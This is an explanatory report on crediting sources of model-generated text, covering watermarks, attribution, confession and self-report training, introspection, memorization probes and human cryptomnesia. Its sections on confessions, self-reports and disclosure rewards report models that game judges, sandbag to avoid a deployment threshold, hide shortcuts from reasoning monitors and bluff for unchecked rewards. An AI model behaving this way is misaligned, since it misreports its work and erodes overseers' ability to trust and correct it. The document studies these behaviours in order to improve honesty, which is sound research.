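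Payments to large groups would have a firmer basis. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Differences between kinds of text were also consistent across training runs, unlike the rankings of single blocks. A company could run similar tests on small models to set the payment shares of groups such as news publishers and code repositories, though text from real publishers overlaps much more than these four invented kinds of arithmetic text.

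Authors would find it difficult to check what they were owed. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released open-source versions of MAGIC and TrackStar in *Bergson*, but running either requires the model's weights and training text. Attribution scores alone also establish neither copying nor a right to compensation, as *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns.

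*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) outlines an arrangement that relies much less on such scores. Everyone whose work is in the training data would get a public acknowledgment and a share of a license fee. A particular output would require credit only when it closely resembled something rare and creative in the training text. The historian would be paid for the page's inclusion, whatever its influence score, and a repost would not reduce the credit for a distinctive passage as long as someone could establish who wrote it first.

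## Watermarks as evidence of where text came from

Developers build an *output watermark*, a detectable pattern, into everything a model writes so that a later test can show that the text came from that model. Publishers put a *source watermark* in documents before a model trains on them, to show whose text the model learned from. Output watermarks are now widely used, but they are barely detectable in passages that a model recites from memory. Source watermarks can show that a model trained on a large collection, which falls far short of tracing a copied passage to a specific page.

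### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple output watermark:

1. **Split the vocabulary.** Before each token, software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to put a random share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list". The other tokens are red.
2. **Favor green tokens.** The software adds a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token. The scores are logarithms, so a bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
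3. **Count them.** Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without access to the model.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast", and only "grey" is on the green list. The bonus raises the chance of "grey" from 50% to 7.4/8.4, or 88%.

A writer who doesn't know the key will use green tokens at a rate of about γ. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

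*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count, and the denominator is how much that count typically varies by chance. With 140 green tokens out of 200 and γ = 0.5, *z* is 40/√50, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 million tries.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if *z* is above 4, which should happen by chance about once in 33,000 texts. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this rule caught 98.4% of the 200-token passages that a small model wrote as continuations of news-like web pages. The passages contained about 160 green tokens on average.

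### SynthID-Text

The bonus distorts the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly worse. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google's SynthID-Text, which leaves the probabilities alone and changes only how the system picks among likely tokens. It runs a small knockout tournament for each token:

1. The key and the last four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with new scores for each round.
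2. The software draws candidates for the next token using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times.
3. Candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Suppose a model has written "the second flood" and the software draws "took", "destroyed", "wrecked" and "took" again. In the first round, "took" and "wrecked" score 1 and "destroyed" scores 0. The first "took" beats "destroyed", while "wrecked" ties with the other "took" and wins on a coin toss. If "wrecked" scores 1 in the second round and "took" scores 0, the model writes "wrecked".

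The winning token tends to have high scores, so a detector with the key averages the scores of all tokens in a text. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues usually used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates, but software can calculate an equivalent result directly.

When each match has only two candidates, then averaged over the random scores, every token wins as often as the model's own probabilities imply. The watermark therefore shouldn't affect quality, and Google found no sign that it did. In a live experiment with about 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02% between marked and unmarked responses. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the tournament made generating each token take 0.57% longer. Google then put the watermark into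 Gemini.

Watermarks can be hard to detect, especially in short passages. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the open-source version on two open models and set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. The researchers used the plain average score, and Google's trained detector may do better, but no company has published error rates for the detector it uses.

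Many more people read watermarked text now than in 2024. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to *Watermarking* (2026). Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

### Why recited passages carry little signal

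A watermark needs choices, and a model that recites a memorized passage has almost none. Suppose a model that knows *A Tale of Two Cities* has reached "it was the age of" and gives "foolishness" a probability of 99%. If "foolishness" is red and every alternative is green, a bonus of δ = 2 raises the combined chance of the alternatives from 1% to

0.01 × 7.4 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 7.4) = 7%

If only half of that remaining 1% is green, a green token is chosen 3.6% of the time. Dickens chose his words without knowing the key, so about half of them will be green by chance, and the bonus will rarely change the others. In a passage of only such predictable tokens, about 51.8% would be green. That gives a *z* of about 0.5 for 200 tokens, and the passage would need about 13,000 tokens to reach 4.

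Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that the watermarked outputs their detector missed typically involved memorized text, though some were formulaic, such as lists of dates and times. In one case, they gave their model the start of a news story about a sports team, and it continued with a player's remarks nearly word for word, starting "we copped a few floggings". The output was the same with and without the watermark. Its *z* was −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than chance would produce.

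SynthID-Text has the same weakness. If "foolishness" has a probability of 99%, both candidates in a match are "foolishness" 98% of the time, and no score can separate them. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". Code is often just as constrained. In Nemecek and colleagues' test, between 25% and 31% of code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and detection on code was barely better than guessing.

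A green-list watermark can also change what a model recites. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (2024) reports that watermarks made models less likely to reproduce training text verbatim, with a moderate loss of quality. The arithmetic above shows why. Without a watermark, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% recites 50 tokens without an error 61% of the time. With the bonus, and half of the alternatives green, it does so only about 31% of the time, though a recitation with one wrong word is still a near-verbatim copy.

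A missing watermark signal could in principle be a clue to copying. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' settings, 50 tokens of ordinary watermarked prose would contain about 40 green ones (*z* = 4.2), so a recited stretch of that length would stand out in an otherwise watermarked answer. However, names, formulas and text a person had pasted in would look much the same. SynthID-Text's signal is also too weak for this, since its detector often misses watermarked passages of 400 tokens.

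### The mark names the model

Even a perfect detector could not identify whose words or ideas a text contains. If someone asks Claude to translate the invented local historian's page about the Harrow Lane ferry, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries Claude's watermark even though all of the research is the historian's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists proofreading, translation and summaries as cases in which Claude may not be the original author.

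A negative result is also easy to misread. According to *Watermarking*, unmarked text may come from a person, from another company's model, or from the same company's model with its watermark switched off or removed. Rewriting generally weakens watermarks, and a thorough paraphrase usually removes them. Few readers can run the test. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to eligible organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to businesses that must check their own output.

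Some watermarks can carry a short message, such as a model's version number, because the message determines which key the software uses. A developer could put a source's name in that message, but another method would first have to identify the source.

### Adding a mark to existing text

Authors could instead mark their own writing, so that any copy carries the mark. PAN, a workshop series on identifying the origin and style of texts, held its first competition on watermarking text in 2026. Each competing program adds a watermark to an existing text (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). The organizers then alter the text in ways the competitors don't know in advance, and the program has to tell whether the watermark is there.

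PAN's *Text Watermarking* reports that the winning program reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4% on political speeches, compared with 72.0% for a baseline that used the green-list method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of marked texts a program recognized and the share of unmarked texts it correctly identified as unmarked, so guessing scores 50%.

The winner also kept much more of the original wording. It scored 0.948 on BLEU, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1, while the baseline scored 0.014. The green-list method chooses words as a model writes, so the baseline presumably had to rewrite each speech. One competitor nearly matched the winner's accuracy, at 81.9%, but its BLEU was only 0.071, and few authors would accept that much rewording of their own work.

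These scores are too low to justify accusing anyone of copying, since even the winner was wrong about one text in six. The competition also tested marks in texts that software had altered directly. Detecting a mark would be much harder if a model had learned from the marked text and later written about the same subject.

### WASA

WASA (watermark-based source attribution) is designed for that case. It trains a model to add a mark to its own output that names the *data provider* whose text the output draws on. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, describe how it works:

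1. **Assign marks.** Each provider gets a sequence of ten invisible characters. There are six characters to choose from, which allows about 60 million different marks.
2. **Mark typical sentences.** Software finds the 20% of a provider's sentences with the most distinctive vocabulary and inserts the mark at a random point in each.
3. **Train.** An existing model continues training on the marked text and learns which marks go with which kinds of writing. A separate part of its output layer handles the invisible characters, so they don't compete with ordinary words.
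4. **Decode.** The trained model inserts marks as it writes, and software looks up the provider.

In the main test, each provider was a field of research, such as astrophysics, represented by its papers. The model received the start of a marked sentence, without the mark, and continued it. Wang and colleagues counted a mark in the output as correct if it belonged to the provider of that sentence. For comparison, they used the word-search formula BM25 to find the provider whose text best matched the output.

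| Providers | BM25 | WASA with GPT-2 Large | WASA with Llama 2 7B | Right provider in Llama 2's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 74.8% | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| 25 | 46.1% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| 50 | 26.9% | 56.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% |

Accuracy continued to fall as the number of providers grew to 500, the most tested. When each provider was a single book, Llama 2 identified the right one out of ten 83.3% of the time. It did best on Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 1* (98.7%) and worst on Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* (65.3%), perhaps because the ten also included *David Copperfield* and other Victorian novels.

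In 500 trials with GPT-2, about 126 outputs carried the wrong mark. These errors are hard to spot because every wrong mark belonged to another real provider, so a reader would see a plausible credit to a provider that had nothing to do with the text.

WASA's marks also depend on what a text resembles, which may differ from what the model relied on. When Wang and colleagues removed the marks from outputs and had the model predict them again from the words alone, it was right 71.6% of the time. This is useful if someone deletes the invisible characters, but it also means the model is sorting texts by subject and style. It would presumably assign a mark just as readily to an astrophysics paper that wasn't in its training data.

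They also tested the model on fields it had not trained on and report that it never produced those fields' marks, which is unsurprising because it had never seen them. A more informative test would check how often the model credits one of its known providers for text in those fields.

Wang and colleagues don't count a single document as a provider because it contains too little text to learn from, so the historian could not take part. They also assume that providers differ noticeably from one another and that the company training the model is honest. A company that didn't want to credit anyone could delete the invisible characters before training.

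### Traces of marked training text

Publishers can't count on that kind of cooperation, so other researchers have looked for marks that leave a trace in a model whether or not its developer wants them to. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) shows that output watermarks can do this. If one company fine-tunes its model on text from another company's watermarked model, the new model becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens. The other company can detect this by counting green tokens in the new model's output. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, meaning that a result that strong would occur less than once in 100,000 tests of models that had not trained on such text.

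*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies the idea to test questions, whose publishers want to know if a model was trained on them. An auditor who has the model's weights can run a more sensitive test by feeding the marked questions into the model, recording its most likely token at each position, and counting how many of these tokens are green. The trace is stronger when marked text makes up more of the training data and when the model has fitted that text more closely.

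Text by a human author has no green-list watermark, and few authors would want a model to rewrite their work to add one. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) propose a method in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that needs only small edits. It picks random pairs of words and makes each pair occur together more often across a collection of texts, without changing what the texts mean. A model fine-tuned on the collection then tends to use those words together. In tests on four models and three datasets, Huang et al. detected this tendency from generated text alone, with a p-value below 0.01. Detection still worked when the marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

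All of these tests need a lot of output because the trace in any one passage is tiny. Suppose training on marked text raises a model's share of green tokens from 50% to 51%. The *z* statistic would reach 4 after 40,000 tokens, which an auditor can easily collect, but it would be only about 0.14 for a copied passage of 50 tokens. An auditor can therefore use the trace to prove that a company used a publisher's archive, but not to decide whether one paragraph came from it. The results above come from fine-tuning, in which marked text can be a much larger share of the data than it would be in pretraining.

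### Sequences planted in documents

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) adapts mapmakers' long-standing practice of adding fictitious streets to catch copyists. The researchers inserted made-up sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on a collection that included those books. Existing tests failed to detect that the model had trained on the books, but long traps repeated 1,000 times in a book were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. This means that the test ranked a trap from the training data above one that wasn't in it three times out of four.

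That accuracy is modest, given that the same odd sequence appears in the book a thousand times. Developers also routinely remove repeated text before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the copies slightly so that they aren't removed, but acknowledges that traps probably make the text less readable and that a determined developer could still find them.

Marks made of invisible characters leave the visible text unchanged. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), each mark consists of a hidden cue and a hidden reply. A publisher receives *K* marks, puts one into its documents and keeps the others unused. An auditor then gives the model text containing each cue and counts how often the matching reply appears. If the model was not trained on the documents, the published mark is no more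 likely than the others to have the highest count. Requiring it to rank among the top *k* therefore limits the false-positive rate to *k*/*K*, or 1% if it must rank first out of 100.

Planted facts are harder to filter out because they look like ordinary prose. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes adding passages about an invented entity to the training data, then asking the model about it. Models still produced the invented facts after further training, and an auditor only needs to be able to question the model. But the historian would have to publish falsehoods about local history, which readers and models might then repeat.

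A planted mark has an advantage over influence scores when someone else copies the page. If a news site reposts the historian's text unchanged, it reposts the mark too, so a positive test still identifies the historian as the original source of the marked text. But the test would show only that the model had trained on some copy of that text. If the model wrote that a flood closed the ferry in 1911, the mark would not show whether the model had learned this from the historian.

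## Training models to report their own copying

Developers can train models to report faults such as breaking an instruction or cheating on a test, but the evidence is mixed on whether a model can detect when it is reciting someone else's text. No published study appears to have trained a model to disclose its own copying and then tested the result.

### Willingness and ability

Suppose a model writes the invented ferry sentence word for word, and a user asks whether the sentence is copied. The model could wrongly answer "no" for two reasons. It may have information that the sentence is copied, but training may have favored answers that make its work look original. Or its processing may not distinguish a recited sentence from a new one, in which case training it to be honest won't help.

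A model's ability to report that it copied a sentence depends largely on where the sentence came from. If the local historian's page is in the model's input, the model can compare its answer with the page. If the sentence came from the weights, the model has no page to check, and the only clue would be in its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. People have a similar problem when they mistake a remembered idea for their own.

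### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train for willingness. A *confession* is a second output that reports on the first:

1. **Answer.** The model responds to a request and receives the usual reward for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. **Confess.** A system message asks for a report. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether it did, and notes anything uncertain.
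3. **Score.** A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness.
4. **Keep the rewards apart.** The report's score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating loses nothing.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. It then tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to get it to scheme, cheat, break instructions and invent facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those without a violation, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in 22% of cases, it would have left one violation in five unconfessed.

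A model could try to fool the confession judge as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can instead point to the line of code that cheats. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one.

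One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. When a user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. During training, the judge caught fewer and fewer of these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to confess to nearly 100% of its failures.

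Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to admit that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

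Copying is harder for a model to confess to than a wrong word count. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. A model that recites a memorized sentence usually hasn't been told to copy or to avoid copying, so its failure to flag the sentence would probably be more like these misses than like cheating.

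The evidence is also harder to check. A judge can count the words in a sentence, but it can't confirm that the ferry sentence is copied without searching the training text. A confession also covers only the instructions it lists. As Barak and colleagues acknowledge, a model may answer honestly only about what developers think to ask. Developers who want a model to report copying would have to explicitly require it.

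### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a simpler method on GPT-4.1. They generated 385 factual questions and made two training examples from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model truthfully replies yes or no. *Self-report fine-tuning* on these 770 examples therefore teaches the model to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

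The researchers then gave the model long tasks, each with a goal that they instructed it in the prompt to keep confidential. In one, it arranged travel for conference visitors but had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it worked as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address.

When asked directly, the original model always denied having a hidden goal, for an F1 score of 0. After training, the score was 0.98, and the model admitted to a nonexistent goal in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the secret goals, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The trained model still confessed when the prompt supplied an innocent cover story. Asking whether it was causing harm worked less well, partly because some of the goals weren't obviously harmful.

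These results concern the model's willingness to report information it already had, since the secret goal was in the prompt. Li and colleagues note that the model reported its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. A model that copies from a retrieved page is in much the same position, because the page is in its input, but a model that recites from its weights is not.

Self-report training also seems to improve honesty only if it corrects answers that would otherwise have been dishonest. Li and colleagues' method had almost no effect in a follow-up test without the deliberate mistakes, evidently because GPT-4.1 already answered the training questions about its mistakes honestly. Anthropic researchers trained models on self-reports in situations where the models would otherwise have lied. Average honesty across five unrelated tests rose from 27% to 52%, even though three of the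 tests used models previously trained to lie. The researchers also tried reserving a section of the output for honest statements, but the models told the same lies there.

OpenAI's improvement may have come more from thoroughness than from honesty. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before any confession training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after. A more thorough model would be useful for finding copied passages, but one that just admits to more faults would also flag more original sentences as copied.

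### How training can discourage disclosure

Training can also make a model less open about what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

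In a run where the reward depended on the reasoning, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison makes it likely that tying the reward to the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was not part of any production model.

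If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, a model can give up the shortcut or leave out the words that reveal it. The same could happen with copying if users give lower ratings to answers with a notice such as "this sentence is reproduced" and the developer trains the model on those ratings. The model could then raise its reward by dropping the notice while keeping the copied sentence. A developer who wants less copying should measure it with software and penalize the copied text, but reward the notice only for being accurate.

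### What models can report about themselves

A model would need some form of *introspection* to recognize recited text without looking anything up. Here, introspection means that the model reports something about its own processing that an observer couldn't work out from the text alone.

A model predicts a memorized passage with near certainty, so high probability is the obvious clue to recitation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether 21 open models could report the probabilities they assign. They measured which of two sentences or possible next words each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better.

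Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random starting weights. The answers therefore seem to reflect knowledge of English that similar models share. None of the models were trained specifically for the task, so the result doesn't rule out that training could help.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment closer to the question of copying. In the original experiment, models had to predict whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the input, such as "The capital of France is Rome", had the stronger influence on their processing. The models' predictions were better than chance, which seemed to show introspection.

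Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no information about the model's later processing. On one version of the task, the classifier was right 57% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48% for the model itself. The two names alone evidently provided much of the information needed to answer.

In another experiment, researchers altered models' activations directly and found that Claude models could sometimes detect the change. Singh and colleagues added a control in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, and four open models often reported this as tampering too. They may have detected something unusual without identifying its cause. A model trained to report copying could make the same kind of mistake and flag any sentence in Victorian prose as copied.

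Two results described by Singh and colleagues are more encouraging. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than another model with the same information did. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately, and controls ruled out guessing from the input. The models may have drawn on stored facts about themselves rather than observed their own processing. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but an accurate copying notice would be useful to readers either way.

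Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a related ability. They asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether the models knew the answers. They scored the results with a measure called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model reports knowing the answer, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for incorrectly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. If a model answers "yes" for 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong, the positions are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A d′ of 0 is chance, and Park and colleagues treat 2.5 as near perfect.

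Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, tests every copy on both kinds of question, and moves the model toward the copies that did best. It raised the scores of five small open models from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Without this training, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. The training also helped with invented facts that a model had just learned, so familiarity with a topic can't explain the whole improvement.

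The results show that training can make a model better at reporting what its weights contain, an ability that disclosure would require, although knowing a fact is different from knowing that a sentence is someone else's.

### Probes for recited text

Instead of relying on the model's own statements, a developer could also use a *probe*, a test that reads the activations directly. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a single activation in layer 10 of a model distinguished memorized tokens from others with 99% accuracy. In one example, a neuron's values differed between a speech the model had memorized and one it had not. This is consistent with the ParaPO results of Chen and colleagues, which held for passages outside the training pairs.

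The 2024 paper warns that the activation's strength doesn't necessarily show how well the model has memorized a token and may partly reflect something else. That could be fame, since the speeches a model has memorized are usually famous. A harder test would include obscure pages that the model has memorized and new sentences in the style of famous speeches.

Even a very accurate probe would raise some false alarms. If it flagged 1% of tokens that weren't copied, a 500-token answer with no copied text would contain about five false alarms. Software would have to look for long runs of flagged tokens instead, and would then miss some short quotations.

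Two related papers don't settle the matter. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes classifiers that use activations to predict whether a model will memorize or generalize, but it uses simple inference and addition problems instead of prose. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses activations to decide whether a model or a person wrote a text, but both answers are partly true when a model recites the historian's sentence.

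Researchers also need to know which passages a model has memorized before they can test a probe. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) examines this problem with 20 text sequences and 20 images planted in a model's training data. Different measures of memorization could disagree, which would change the false positive and false negative rates. A probe trained on labels from one measure would learn to reproduce that measure's errors.

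### A reward for disclosure

Developers could combine these methods to train disclosure directly. The model would write an answer and then, in a separate output, list any passages it had reproduced. Developers could use corpus matching to create the labels, excluding stock phrases, standard licenses and text the user had supplied.

The reward should reflect the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is copied, *c*_F the cost of a false flag, and *c*_M the cost of a missed copy. Flagging the passage has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_F, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* *c*_M. Flagging is therefore better when

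*p* > *c*_F / (*c*_F + *c*_M)

If a missed copy is four times as bad as a false flag, the model should flag any passage with more than a 20% chance of being copied. If a false flag is three times as bad as a missed copy, it should flag only passages with more than a 75% chance. The historian would probably prefer the first rule, while a novelist who uses the model for drafting might prefer the second. Subtracting *c*_F for each false flag and *c*_M for each missed copy would reward the model for following the rule, if the labels are right.

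Incomplete labels could teach the model to claim that a passage is new without knowing whether it is. A search of part of the web can confirm that a passage is copied, but not that it is new. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the same imbalance in computer code. Their models had to say whether a program was correct. To call it buggy, a model had to supply an input that made the program fail, which software could check. The training rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it.

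Let *b* be the reward for the unchecked answer, *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* now the chance that an attempt to show a bug succeeds. On a buggy program, an honest attempt gets an average reward of *pr* and a bluff gets *b*, so models should stay honest if *pr*/*b* is above 1. None of the runs above 1 ended in persistent bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because training improved the models' attempts before bluffing became dominant. But setting the reward for bugs too high caused false alarms. When *pr*/*b* was 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

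Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 0.5 for saying "nothing here is copied", without checking the claim, and a reward of 1 for flagging a passage that a search confirms was copied. If the search confirms 40% of the model's flags on copied passages, *pr*/*b* is 0.8, and the model would probably learn to claim that everything is original. Raising the reward for confirmed flags to 2 would raise the ratio to 1.6. A developer who has the full training text can do better by searching it to check both claims, at least for verbatim copies. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, either answer could earn a reward only with valid proof, and the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest.

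The reward would also need to account for answer quality. Park and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for judging its own knowledge could give wrong answers on purpose and then truthfully say it didn't know. A model rewarded only for accurate disclosure could likewise recite Dickens in every answer and correctly disclose the copying. Park and colleagues avoided this by also rewarding correct answers, and disclosure training could do the same.

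A convincing test of the trained model would need a control like Song and colleagues'. Researchers could train two nearly identical models, only one of which had seen a particular set of pages, and give both the same disclosure training. Each model would then judge passages from those pages. If both flagged them equally often, the flags would reflect the passages' style rather than anything the first model had memorized.

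### Why most flags could be wrong

Copying is uncommon in ordinary answers, so even fairly accurate self-reports would include many false alarms. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 2% of which contain copied passages. It flags 80% of the answers with copied passages (its recall, or *sensitivity*) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
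| Answers with copied passages | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Answers without copied passages | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, about 25%, are right. By the threshold rule, showing such a flag is worthwhile only if missing a copy is more than about three times as bad as raising a false flag. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false flags to 98 and make 62% of the flags right. If only 0.9% of answers contained copies, the rate of Comma's long matches after everyday sentences, about 13% of the flags would be right at the original sensitivity and specificity.

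The invented detector is also more accurate than current evidence justifies. Its sensitivity and specificity correspond to a d′ of about 2.5, while Park and colleagues' trained models reached only about 1 on a different task, judging what they knew. With a d′ of 1 and the same 5% false-positive rate, a model would flag about 52 of the 200 answers that contain copies, and only about one in ten of all its flags would be correct.

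A developer could run a corpus search on the 650 flagged answers and show readers only the confirmed flags. But this would leave out the 40 copies the model didn't flag, so a developer that can search every answer should do that instead. Self-reports would be more useful for models whose developers publish the weights but not the training text, because users can't run the search themselves. But those users would have no easy way to tell the 160 correct flags from the 490 false ones.

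## How well people credit sources and software finds copied text

People also lose track of sources. In memory experiments, they claim other people's ideas as their own even when doing so could lose them money. Medical researchers misrepresent a source in about one citation in six, and the software that universities use to find copied text misses most paraphrased text. These results give a standard for judging models, although none comes from quite the same task.

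### Remembering where an idea came from

*Source memory* is memory for where, when or how a person learned something. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, remembering the source is usually harder than remembering the thing itself. The paper gives the example of someone who remembers a good dish but has to work out which restaurant served it.

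The leading explanation is the *source monitoring framework*, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. In this framework, people judge where a memory came from when they recall it, using the details they stored. Some of these judgments are quick and automatic, while others take deliberate reasoning. For example, *Memory of Fictional Information* describes a reader who remembers reading a novel in a particular armchair and deduces that a "fact" came from that novel. People make more mistakes if they paid little attention when they learned the information or if two possible sources were similar.

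One such mistake is *cryptomnesia*, which Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) define in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* as claiming another person's idea without remembering having encountered it before. For example, someone who read the local historian's page years ago might suggest that a flood must have ended the Harrow Lane ferry, sincerely believing the idea is new. Gingerich and Sullivan reviewed two decades of research and consider source monitoring the most plausible explanation for such errors.

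### Claiming other people's ideas

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy brought cryptomnesia into the laboratory in 1989. Their experiment has three stages:

1. **Generate.** Members of a group take turns giving answers, such as examples of a category.
2. **Recall own.** Later, each person lists the answers he or she gave and leaves out everyone else's.
3. **Generate new.** Each person gives further answers that nobody in the group has given.

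The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's summary of the results. The students worked in groups of four. 75% of them listed at least one of someone else's answers when trying to recall their own, and 70% repeated at least one old answer as new. Errors were much rarer as a share of answers, between 3% and 9% according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The two sets of figures are compatible because a person who gives 16 answers, with an 8% chance of error in each, has a 74% chance of making at least one error.

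Some of these errors may have been guesses. As Hollins, Lange and colleagues explain in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), Brown and Murphy required people to list as many answers as they had originally given, so people who had forgotten a few might have filled the gaps with answers they knew were wrong. But later researchers let people leave blanks and still found plagiarism. In *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, a simulation of people guessing whatever came to mind could not reproduce the pattern of errors. The rate of plagiarism also depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

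Hollins and colleagues also asked people to recall their partner's answers. People credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own, which suggests that the cause is poor source memory rather than a wish for credit.

Warnings and money don't prevent plagiarism. Experimenters routinely tell participants to leave out other people's answers, but participants still include some. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added a financial incentive and found that it didn't change which ideas people plagiarized most, though it may have lowered the overall rate somewhat.

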